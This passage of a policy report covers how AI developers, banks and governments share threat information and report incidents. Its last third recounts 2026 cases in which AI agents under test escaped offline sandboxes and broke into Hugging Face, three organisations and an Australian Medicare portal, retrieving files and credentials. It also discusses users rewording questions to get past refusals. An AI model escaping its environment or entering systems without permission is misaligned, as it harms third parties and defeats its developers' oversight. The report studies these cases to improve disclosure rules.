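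Anthropic's lattice research roughly followed this pattern. The company told outside experts and the government, then waited two weeks before publishing. But the experts had nothing to repair, so they spent the time checking the claim and working out what it meant for real systems. Readers could compare Anthropic's account with an independent one on the day the papers appeared.

The other discoveries followed the pattern only at the start. The finders told the government privately, and at least one company that could protect a large share of internet traffic received a briefing. The rest of the pattern does not apply, because no single company can repair an algorithm that everyone uses. NIST can change a standard, but it cannot install the new version in existing products, such as a pump that a hospital bought ten years ago. It notes that organisations have to replace algorithms in protocols,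 applications, software, hardware, firmware and infrastructure. The security company QuSecure explained in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* that many applications and devices also come with their own copy of the cryptography, so their owners must update each one separately.

The eight companies that signed the joint call come closest to filling the role of a vendor. Together they run browsers, phones, cloud services and much of the traffic between websites and visitors, so they can upgrade many users without asking them to do anything. According to Whitehouse, about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Upgrading the rest, along with equipment inside buildings that never connects to a big company's servers, will take much longer.

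This leaves no obvious date for publication. Publishing after three months would expose everyone who had not finished upgrading. Waiting for everyone to finish could take until 2035 or later, and another AI model might well find the same weakness first. Even a vague warning helps attackers, who now know that there is something to look for. But if the details stay secret, independent cryptographers cannot check whether the discovery is real or how serious it is. Officials could reduce that problem by letting a group like CIRG examine the work in confidence and publish only its judgement of the danger.

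Telling the NSA first is also complicated by the agency's two roles. A software company that learns of a flaw in its product normally wants to fix it. The NSA protects American systems, but it also intercepts foreign communications, and a secret weakness in encryption could help it intercept more. Nothing public suggests that the NSA delayed its warning for this reason, and telling everyone to upgrade would undermine any plan to exploit the weakness. However, outsiders do not know how much time passed between the companies' disclosures and 2 December.

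### Who was told, and by what rule

Companies that compete fiercely told the government about their discoveries through an informal channel, and eight firms agreed on a common text within hours of the NSA's announcement. A formal process might have been slower.

It is much less clear who else knew. Prince confirmed that Cloudflare had a briefing, but it is unknown whether all seven other signatories had one or whether some merely agreed to support the government's advice. Some versions of the joint call listed SpaceX and others did not, and Elon Musk explained that he had been busy and "missed the request". Missing a request to join a press statement is harmless, but it would be serious if companies had been told of the weakness itself in a way that was as easy to miss. Members of Congress were asking for a briefing two days before the warning. It is also unclear whether British officials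 knew more than what was in the NSA's release.

Officials have not cited any rule that required the companies to come forward. Duties to report incidents would be a poor fit, because a model that finds a mathematical weakness at its developer's request has not hurt anyone or exceeded its authorisation. Nobody has said that these disclosures passed through the voluntary testing framework under Executive Order 14409. It is also unclear what legal protection the companies had for sharing what they knew. Another developer with a similar discovery might keep it secret, perhaps on a server that a thief could break into. No publicly known rule would oblige the government to warn a hospital about the discovery.

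CIRG asked AI companies to share their successful attacks, and also which systems they tried and failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. A company has little reason to tell the NSA about a failed attack, but these results would help a hospital decide which of its systems can safely wait.

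## How banks share threat information with the state and with each other

The AI companies that warned the government about encryption did so informally, but American banks have long had rules for comparable warnings. Banks report suspicious customers to the Treasury, share information about those customers with other banks, and exchange warnings about hackers.

### The suspicious activity report

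Suppose a café owner who normally deposits $3,000 a week starts depositing $9,000 in cash almost every day and sending it abroad the same evening. The bank's software flags the account, and an employee looks for an innocent explanation, such as the sale of a second business. If she finds none, the bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

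*Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the rule's text on the government's eCFR website, requires a bank to report transactions that total at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has "reason to suspect" any of three things. The first is that the money comes from crime, and the second is that the customer is trying to evade reporting rules. The café owner's deposits look like evasion because banks must separately report cash transactions above $10,000. The third is that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. Because "reason to suspect" is enough, a bank can break the rule by overlooking something it should have noticed.

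The bank must file its report within 30 days of first detecting the facts that prompted it, or within 60 days if it has not identified a suspect. If the matter is urgent, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately. It keeps the supporting records for five years and gives them to investigators on request.

Bank employees may not tell the café owner about the report or disclose anything that would reveal it exists. If a court subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse to produce it and tell FinCEN about the request. FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010) makes clear that officials are also bound to secrecy. A suspect who learned of a report could move his money before anyone acted.

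In return, banks get a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects them from being sued or prosecuted for sharing information in a specified way. The café owner cannot win damages from the bank for reporting him or failing to warn him, even if he is innocent. The protection also covers voluntary reports below the $5,000 line. Banks have still worried about its limits. The head of the agency that supervises national banks once backed legislation to confirm that the protection was absolute and did not depend on good faith, according to Morgan Lewis' *FinCEN promotes use of section 314b safe harbor*.

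### Millions of reports, little feedback

FinCEN received about 4.6 million SARs in the 2023 fiscal year, from banks and other businesses such as casinos and money-transfer firms. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in 2020 that more than 70% of investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six law enforcement agencies had consulted reports filed under the same law. Because this estimate counts people rather than reports, it doesn't show what share of the reports was useful.

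Many reports probably help nobody, because banks have a strong incentive to file too many. Wilfully failing to file can bring a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison, according to Terms.Law's *SAR Filing Requirements Under BSA*. An unnecessary report takes some staff time, and the safe harbour protects the bank from liability to the customer. A compliance officer who is unsure about the café owner will therefore file, which banks call defensive filing. This is sensible for each bank, but it leaves investigators with more weak reports to search through.

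Banks also complain that they get little feedback on the reports they file. When the government created the single database for SARs in 1996, FinCEN expected that banks would eventually receive information about trends and patterns in the reports. The GAO found in 2019 that agencies still did not regularly provide feedback or figures on how useful the reports were. Without feedback, a bank cannot learn which of its suspicions were worth reporting, so it has little basis for filing fewer reports.

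The government also sends some information to banks. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the anti-terrorism law of 2001, investigators can ask banks through FinCEN whether they hold accounts for named suspects. These requests help a bank find a particular person, but the bank does not learn from them whether its earlier reports were any good.

### What banks may tell each other

Money launderers often spread their business over several banks, so that each sees only a fragment. Section 314(b) of the same Act lets financial institutions voluntarily share information about people and organisations they suspect of money laundering or terrorism. Sphinx's *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing* lists four conditions for the section's safe harbour from liability: a bank must notify FinCEN that it is taking part, check that the other institution has done so, share for a permitted purpose and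 have procedures to keep the information confidential.

In the café owner's case, his bank could call the bank that receives his transfers and describe the deposits. The second bank might reply that four other cafés were sending money to the same account. The two could then file a joint suspicious activity report (SAR). If they don't file jointly, neither may reveal that it has filed a report, although both may discuss the underlying facts.

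On 12 June 2026 FinCEN confirmed in a new fact sheet that Section 314(b) lets banks share information about fraud, including in real time, without having to show that it concerns a customer of the receiving bank. The law itself had not changed, but Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* noted that earlier ambiguities about its scope may have discouraged banks from taking part. Legal protection evidently does not persuade most firms to share information. Only about 6,100 institutions take part, out of more than 324,000 that file reports under the bank secrecy laws, according to Sphinx, a compliance vendor. That is less than 2%, although many of the rest are small businesses with little to share.

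### Warnings about hackers, and a law close to expiry

Banks use a separate channel to share information about attacks on their own computers. The industry set up FS-ISAC, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, as a membership body in 1999, after a presidential directive encouraged such centres. If a bank finds malicious software on an employee's laptop and sees that it contacts an internet address, the bank can send that address to FS-ISAC, anonymously if it prefers, and other members can block it the same day. A colour label shows how widely recipients may share the warning. Banks can share these warnings without accusing a customer, and those that contribute may later benefit from other members' warnings.

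The main legal protection for this kind of exchange is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as a malicious address, and "defensive measures", such as a way to block it. The Act protects companies from lawsuits when they share these with the government or each other under its conditions. It also lets competitors cooperate without breaching antitrust law, which normally makes companies wary of exchanging sensitive information. The Act also gives some protection from regulatory enforcement, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains.

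The Act is in force until 11 December 2026. It expired in the autumn of 2025, when the government partly shut down, and lapsed again early in 2026. Congress has since extended it through temporary spending laws. A long-term renewal has support from both parties, but Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that he wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House has put a renewal to 2035 into its annual defence bill, along with definitions for AI. The Senate had not begun debating its version of the bill by early November.

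The lapses were a rough test of how much the legal protection matters. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share warnings, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have kept new organisations from starting. Established members already had contacts and contracts in place, and they could expect Congress to renew the law. AI developers are mostly new to such sharing, so they may need the protection more than banks do.

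### What AI developers have so far

The nearest AI equivalent to FS-ISAC is an agreement that Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in March 2025 as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, members may share flaws in their models (including jailbreaks), threats to the models (such as attempts to gain unauthorised access) and "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, so a company that discloses a weakness has some assurance that rivals will not use the details to improve their products.

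The agreement is in operation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reported that members had exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their protections. It gave no figures, and nobody outside the Forum has publicly verified these claims. In May the Forum was still piloting the arrangement among its six members. It planned to bring in other frontier developers and was exploring how to share with governments. xAI, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not a member.

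The government's own centre has made less progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, said there was an "ongoing policy dialogue" about the centre and that he knew of no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). There is no public sign that the centre has opened since.

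Part of its work now goes through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July 2026 under Executive Order 14409. AI developers and companies that run essential services report software flaws that AI models have found. Government and industry engineers remove duplicates, check that the flaws are real and decide which to fix first. Gold reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) that officials would not name the companies involved. Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 Act. Industry groups told House leaders that letting the Act lapse would put the whole programme at risk, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

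Responsibility within the government is still unsettled. AI is not one of the 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure, a status that brings benefits such as tailored threat intelligence (Johnson, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, 2026). In November, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that the new task force did not include CISA, and that experts thought it could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. Later that month the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

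These arrangements deal mainly with cyberattacks. Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, thinks they will not suit biology. Much of the evidence on such weapons is classified, so a public list of warning signs, like a list of malicious internet addresses, would leave out much of what matters. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), she proposed an AI "threat fusion center" where government and developers could combine what they know.

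### A user who asks several models about a virus

Suppose someone asks a model how to grow a dangerous virus in larger quantities. After the model refuses, he rewords the question a dozen times, asks where to buy equipment without attracting attention, and complains that a rival developer's model was more helpful. The developer can see this conversation, his email address and his payment card, but not what he asked the rival's model.

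The developer can close his account without anyone's permission. But this tells him that someone has noticed, and he can carry on elsewhere.

The developer may also be able to call the FBI, though no equivalent of the SAR rule requires it to. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what communication and data-storage providers can disclose about their users, but it lets them give the government the contents of messages if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Whether the Act covers conversations with an AI model is unsettled. If it does, the developer's lawyers have to decide whether a dozen alarming questions amount to such an emergency. If it does not, they still have to consider the company's privacy promises and state law.

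Telling the rival is harder still. The 1986 Act is less strict about giving private companies account details than about giving them the contents of messages. But the man's questions are hardly a cyber threat, so the 2015 Act would probably not protect the developer if it passed them on. The Forum's agreement might help if both companies belong to the Forum. Its threat category covers attempts to break into or manipulate models, and his rewording could count as manipulation. The developer could then perhaps identify him as a "potential threat actor", one of the Forum's examples of what members may share. If he had asked his questions and accepted the refusals, probably no category would cover him. The agreement is clearer about sharing the wording of a successful jailbreak than about naming the person who used it.

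A rule modelled on section 314(b) would make this much simpler. Developers would register with a government office and adopt confidentiality procedures. The first developer could then send the man's email address and a description of his questions to registered rivals, who would search their own records. One might find that he had asked its model how to spread a virus through the air. Neither conversation would prove much alone, but together they would justify an urgent joint report to the FBI. The safe harbour would protect both companies if he turned out to have an innocent purpose, such as researching a novel.

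The rule would have gaps. It would be voluntary, so developers could stay out, as most financial firms have. A careful user could use a different name and card for each account, or run an open-weight model at home, where nobody would see anything. The timing would also have to change. Thirty days may be tolerable for a report on a café's finances, but the bank rule's provision for an immediate telephone call would be more useful here.

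### Reporting on a customer and on one's own product

The comparison with banks works best for this kind of user, but banks still have an easier job than AI developers. Money laundering is a crime with a legal definition, and the reporting rule has a dollar threshold. Asking about a virus is usually legal, and most people who do it are students, scientists or just curious.

Defensive filing could therefore be a bigger problem for AI developers than for banks. Suppose a developer has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and its detection system catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. If the developer reported every flagged user, the FBI would receive about 100,000 reports, roughly 1,100 for each real plotter it caught. The developer would have a strong incentive to do this if the law punished missed reports severely and excessive ones not at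 all. It would help to require reports only for a narrow set of behaviors, such as repeated attempts to get past refusals on a short list of pathogens, and for the FBI to tell developers regularly which reports had been useful.

The bank analogy fails when the danger lies in the model itself. In the café case the bank is mostly a witness, but a developer that reports that its model can be jailbroken or can design a more dangerous virus is disclosing a fault in its own product. The report might delay a release, help a rival or become evidence in a lawsuit. The SAR safe harbour would be little help, because it protects a bank from liability for making the report, not for taking part in the laundering. A similar rule for developers would stop a user from suing over his privacy, but it would not stop a victim from suing because the model had helped an attacker.

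The 2015 Act comes closer to what a developer would want, because it limits how regulators can use the information that companies share. Extending this to AI would encourage candour, but it could also let a careless developer escape the consequences of a fault by disclosing it. One solution is to bar regulators from using the report itself as evidence, but still let them investigate and punish the company using evidence they find independently.

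The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports, arguing that companies will say less if joining a discussion exposes them to legal duties. The argument is partly self-interested, because the Forum's members would benefit from lighter obligations, but it is plausible. Engineers would share fewer early suspicions if they had to clear each one with lawyers. Compulsory reports are still needed, though, because companies have little reason to volunteer their most embarrassing faults.

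### Privacy

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no constitutional expectation of privacy in the records their banks kept. Courts may not extend that reasoning to private conversations with AI models, in which people discuss their illnesses, marriages and political views, often in more detail than a bank statement could reveal. Secret reports are also hard to contest. A biology student who lost access to every major model at once might never find out that one company had wrongly flagged her to the others.

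The usual reply is that companies can share much less than the whole conversation. The 2015 Act requires them to remove personal information that they know is not directly related to a cyber threat. Developers could begin by comparing scrambled versions of email addresses and card numbers, and exchange details only when they found a match. A rule could also forbid developers to close an account solely because of another company's warning, and require them to delete information that revealed no threat.

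These limits would reduce the harm to innocent users, but they would not help someone who never learns that a warning exists. An independent inspector with access to the records could look for mistaken or abusive reports without alerting real suspects. The inspector could also address a version of Paul's worry about free speech, that officials might use a pathogen-reporting channel to ask informally about people whose opinions they dislike. Recording every government request would make such inquiries harder to hide.

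## AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026, and the duty to report

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that agents they were training or testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Each company then had to decide whom to tell about a fault in its own product, and how soon. Google's Gemini model also got into several systems by guessing login details, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The three cases below have the clearest dates. The numbers in brackets count days from the start of each intrusion.

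| | Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | Medicare portal (OpenAI's agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11 to 13 July | Earliest in April | 19 June |
| Developer knew | 20 July (9) | 24 July (85 to 114) | By 12 August (54) |
| Victim knew | By 16 July (5) | 27 July, for two of the three (88 to 117) | Email sent 10 September (83), read 11 September (84) |
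| A government knew | Unclear | Unclear | The victim was a government agency; the prime minister's office knew nine days after the email (92) |
| Public knew | Of the attack, 16 July (5); of OpenAI's part in it, 21 July (10) | 30 July (91 to 120) | 24 September (97) |

Anthropic gave only the month of its earliest intrusion, so its figures are ranges. The Medicare dates are in Australian time, and it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in. OpenAI's delay was 83 days, not the 84 that Australian officials gave, because their figure mixes the two time zones.

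### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test of their hacking skills. They got out of an environment that should have had no internet access and into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that was running with reduced protections.

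Hugging Face detected the intruder, stopped it and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company realised on 20 July that its own agents had carried out the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed how OpenAI found out from a talk the company gave at a security conference. OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

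OpenAI told the public the next day, which was fast, but the behaviour behind the attack had appeared in its research environment more than two months earlier, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their tests. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery does not address this failure, and it may reward a developer for not looking. Banking law deals with the same problem by holding a bank responsible for what it had reason to suspect.

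OpenAI also let in outside investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked at its offices for six days with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. Both periods end a week before OpenAI worked out what had happened. The investigators studied how the agents behaved and cooperated, so OpenAI's own account is the main source for when it learned of the attack and told others.

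### Anthropic found its cases by looking for them

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three cases by the next day. In each, a Claude model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the connection was live, and the model attacked real organisations that it took, at least at first, for part of the exercise. In the most serious case it obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

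Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day the review began. It notified the organisations three days after identifying the cases, although it could reach only two of them at first. Neither had noticed anything. Anthropic told the public three days after notifying the organisations. It did not say when it told any government.

Anthropic took six days to go from discovery to publication, which is quick for a company that had three victims to find. But the evidence of the earliest intrusion had been in its records for about three months, and the company might not have found it until much later if OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI likewise found the Medicare intrusion during a review that it began after that incident. Anthropic's case is a good argument for making some reports public, because a confidential report to a regulator would have alerted Anthropic only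 if the regulator had passed on the warning.

### The Medicare portal and the public inbox

The agent in the Australian case had a harmless assignment to research public spending on medicine. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It got past the portal's restrictions and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

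The most detailed timeline is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, but the company then waited 29 days to report it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company has since said that it meant to give the agencies a detailed account after its investigation, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

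OpenAI eventually sent a five-paragraph notice in which it named the affected page, outlined what the model had done and offered a briefing. Little of this seems to have needed a month's work. Meanwhile, the weakness in the portal was still there for anyone else to use, as Services Australia's own testers confirmed in September. The agency therefore had an ordinary security problem as well as a question about AI, and OpenAI knew about the problem for four weeks before telling the only people who could fix it.

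The government was also slow to respond. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The agency told Australia's cyber security authorities on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the company had offered them.

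Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and said he was deeply disappointed by how long OpenAI had taken to notify the government. His complaint was fair, but a law requiring notice within hours would have achieved little if the notice had gone to the same inbox. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reported that Katy Gallagher, a senior minister, conceded that the agency could manage the inbox better and said it attracted hoaxes. If developers have a duty to report, governments need a matching duty to staff a contact point that developers know about.

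### What California, New York and the EU count as an incident

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
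- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.

The last of these counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The statute sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which must involve killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

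In 2026 legislators amended New York's RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, including its definition of an incident, but they kept a shorter reporting deadline. The act takes effect in January 2027.

The EU's AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report a "serious incident". The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no fixed deadline for these developers. Deadlines appear in the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show how they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The Code also adds serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks, to the incidents in the Act's definition.

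| | Who receives the report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |
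| EU AI Act and Code | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the Act; under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Applying the rules to the Medicare case

Under SB 53, the Medicare intrusion would almost certainly not have counted as a reportable incident. It killed and injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The remaining criterion is deception, and nothing public suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI to get round the Australian agency's restrictions. If the intrusion had counted, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering it to report it. Even if OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, the latest possible date, the report would have been due by 27 August,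 two weeks before the email to Services Australia.

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. If it had been, its 72-hour reporting deadline would have passed on 15 August, 26 days before the email. But its definition would have excluded the intrusion for the same reasons as California's. The Act also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which might exclude an internal model running elsewhere.

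The European rules come closest to requiring a report. An agent that runs commands on a government server, copies internal files and leaves a file behind has arguably committed a serious cybersecurity breach, although the modest consequences make "serious" debatable. If the breach was serious, OpenAI would have had to report it within five days of learning that its model was involved, by 17 August. But OpenAI would have had a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agent ran on an experimental model during internal training. The exemption would be harder to claim if the model were a prototype of a product that OpenAI later sold in Europe.

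So none of the three would clearly have obliged OpenAI to report. Whatever their deadlines, the two American laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, would have failed because they define an incident mainly by how much harm it does. That definition suits emergency response, but it works badly for events that matter mainly as warnings, because the same agent, behaving the same way, might next get into a hospital or a power station.

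The laws also do not ensure that the victim is told. A report under SB 53 goes to an office in California, which may pass it to the federal government and state agencies but has no duty to tell the organisation whose computers the agent entered. Under the European rules, the report would have gone to Brussels. Data-breach laws do not solve this problem, because they generally bind the organisation that held the data, which cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. Anthropic's two victims and Services Australia had not noticed the intrusions into their systems.

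A better rule would define the incident by what the agent did. A developer that learns its model has gained access to someone else's system without permission would have to tell the owner and a public authority at the same time, within a few days, whatever the damage. Successful access is a fairly clear test, and it would have covered all three of these cases.

OpenAI has suggested similar wording. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that on 22 August the company asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. That description fits the Medicare intrusion well, which OpenAI had documented at least ten days before making the proposal and disclosed to Services Australia 19 days after it. As Engadget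 described it, the proposal would require developers to watch for such conduct but not to tell the victim.

### Filings and inquiries after the summer

California's government considers the Hugging Face breach to have fallen below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That view is easy to defend under the parts of the law's definition of a reportable incident that require death, injury or catastrophic harm, but more debatable under the part about deception. OpenAI's agents got around the company's own controls, and the test they were taking was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. The state could still answer that evading a control is not deceiving the developer, or that the breach did not show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

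State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face breach would have been more likely to qualify under that bill than under SB 53, although lawyers could have argued about the word "demonstrably".

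Nothing public shows that any developer has reported these incidents under SB 53 or the European Code. This is weak evidence that none did, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public-records law. Starting in January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of the reports, which should at least show whether any incidents are being reported under the law's definition. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a review of SB 53's first year written for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that California still has to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

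The response in Washington has come from bodies with general powers. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. The FTC could act against a company that misled customers about its safety practices, but it has no incident-reporting deadline to enforce. Members of a Senate subcommittee also wrote to Sam Altman to ask about the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. More scrutiny may follow in 2027, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and several incoming chairs have promised oversight of AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues,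 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Australia has gone further. A taskforce led by the prime minister's department is reviewing how the government handles such incidents, and a separate forensic investigation is examining the intrusion. The government has also asked for urgent advice on whether anyone committed an offence. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, the government's rapid review covers what AI companies should have to report, and its findings will inform legislation the government wants to introduce in 2027.

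Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence invited Altman to a hearing on 6 October. He sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who apologised. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was checking its agents' test records back to November 2025. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said this after the company had been under heavy pressure for two weeks, but it will still make opposing such a law awkward for OpenAI.

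### Early reports, mistakes and liability

Developers have two reasons to resist short reporting deadlines. They often do not know what happened in the first days, so an early report may be wrong. The report may also be used against them. An email explaining how a company's model got into a government server is close to a confession, and officials in Australia went on to ask whether someone had broken the law.

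Early accounts of these incidents contained mistakes. OpenAI revised its description of the Hugging Face breach after publishing it, for instance by adding that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. The Medicare email contained a worse error, because a victim who believes its passwords are safe has no reason to change them. On 10 September OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in a public post on 29 September it said that the model had retrieved some.

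However, OpenAI had known about the intrusion for at least 29 days when it sent the email, and the email was still wrong on the point that mattered most to the recipient. An earlier notice that the model had been inside the server, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out everything the model had taken, would have been more useful. Kwon drew the same lesson at the hearing, saying it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

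The usual solution is to report in stages. Under the European Code, a developer sends an initial report by the deadline, updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days after that. SB 53 is looser but allows a developer to amend a report when it learns more. Operators of nuclear plants have to report in stages because they must alert the authorities within minutes of declaring an emergency.

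OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident shows that a developer can report an incident early and add details later. OpenAI (2026) published a first notice on 21 July, added to it on 29 July, and released its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the first notice. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the changes in OpenAI's account were not a sign of failure, because dated corrections preserve a record of what the company knew and when. Dubach would count it as a failure if a company changed its claims silently. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR argues that a narrow early inquiry can establish the basic facts quickly, but that finding the causes takes longer and requires access to the models, the full records and the staff.

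Reporting in stages addresses concerns about accuracy much better than concerns about liability, because even a provisionally worded first report is an admission. The safe harbour proposed above for companies that disclose faults in their own models would help with regulators. Protecting companies from prosecution and private lawsuits is harder, particularly when the victim is in another country, where courts are not bound by a Californian safe harbour. But failing to report promptly is legally risky too. OpenAI's delay probably did it more harm in Australia than anything in its email. A company with a clear statutory deadline can at least tell its lawyers that it has no choice but to report.

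Too many reports could also be a problem. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and agents that browse the web must run into login pages and blocked requests constantly. If every failed attempt were reportable, agencies would get a flood of defensive filings, as the Treasury does from banks. Limiting the duty to cases where the agent entered a system would prevent most of these filings.

OpenAI has since drawn up its own rules. In August, SiliconANGLE reported, it acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment (behaviour that goes against a developer's intentions) found during training or testing. It published a framework on 16 September, along with six reports. The Medicare intrusion was not among them, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. For security reasons, cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", with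 an initial public notice "as soon as possible". Delaying publication while a victim repairs its systems is reasonable, and security researchers do the same. But OpenAI decides what "as soon as possible" means, and nobody outside the company can enforce it.

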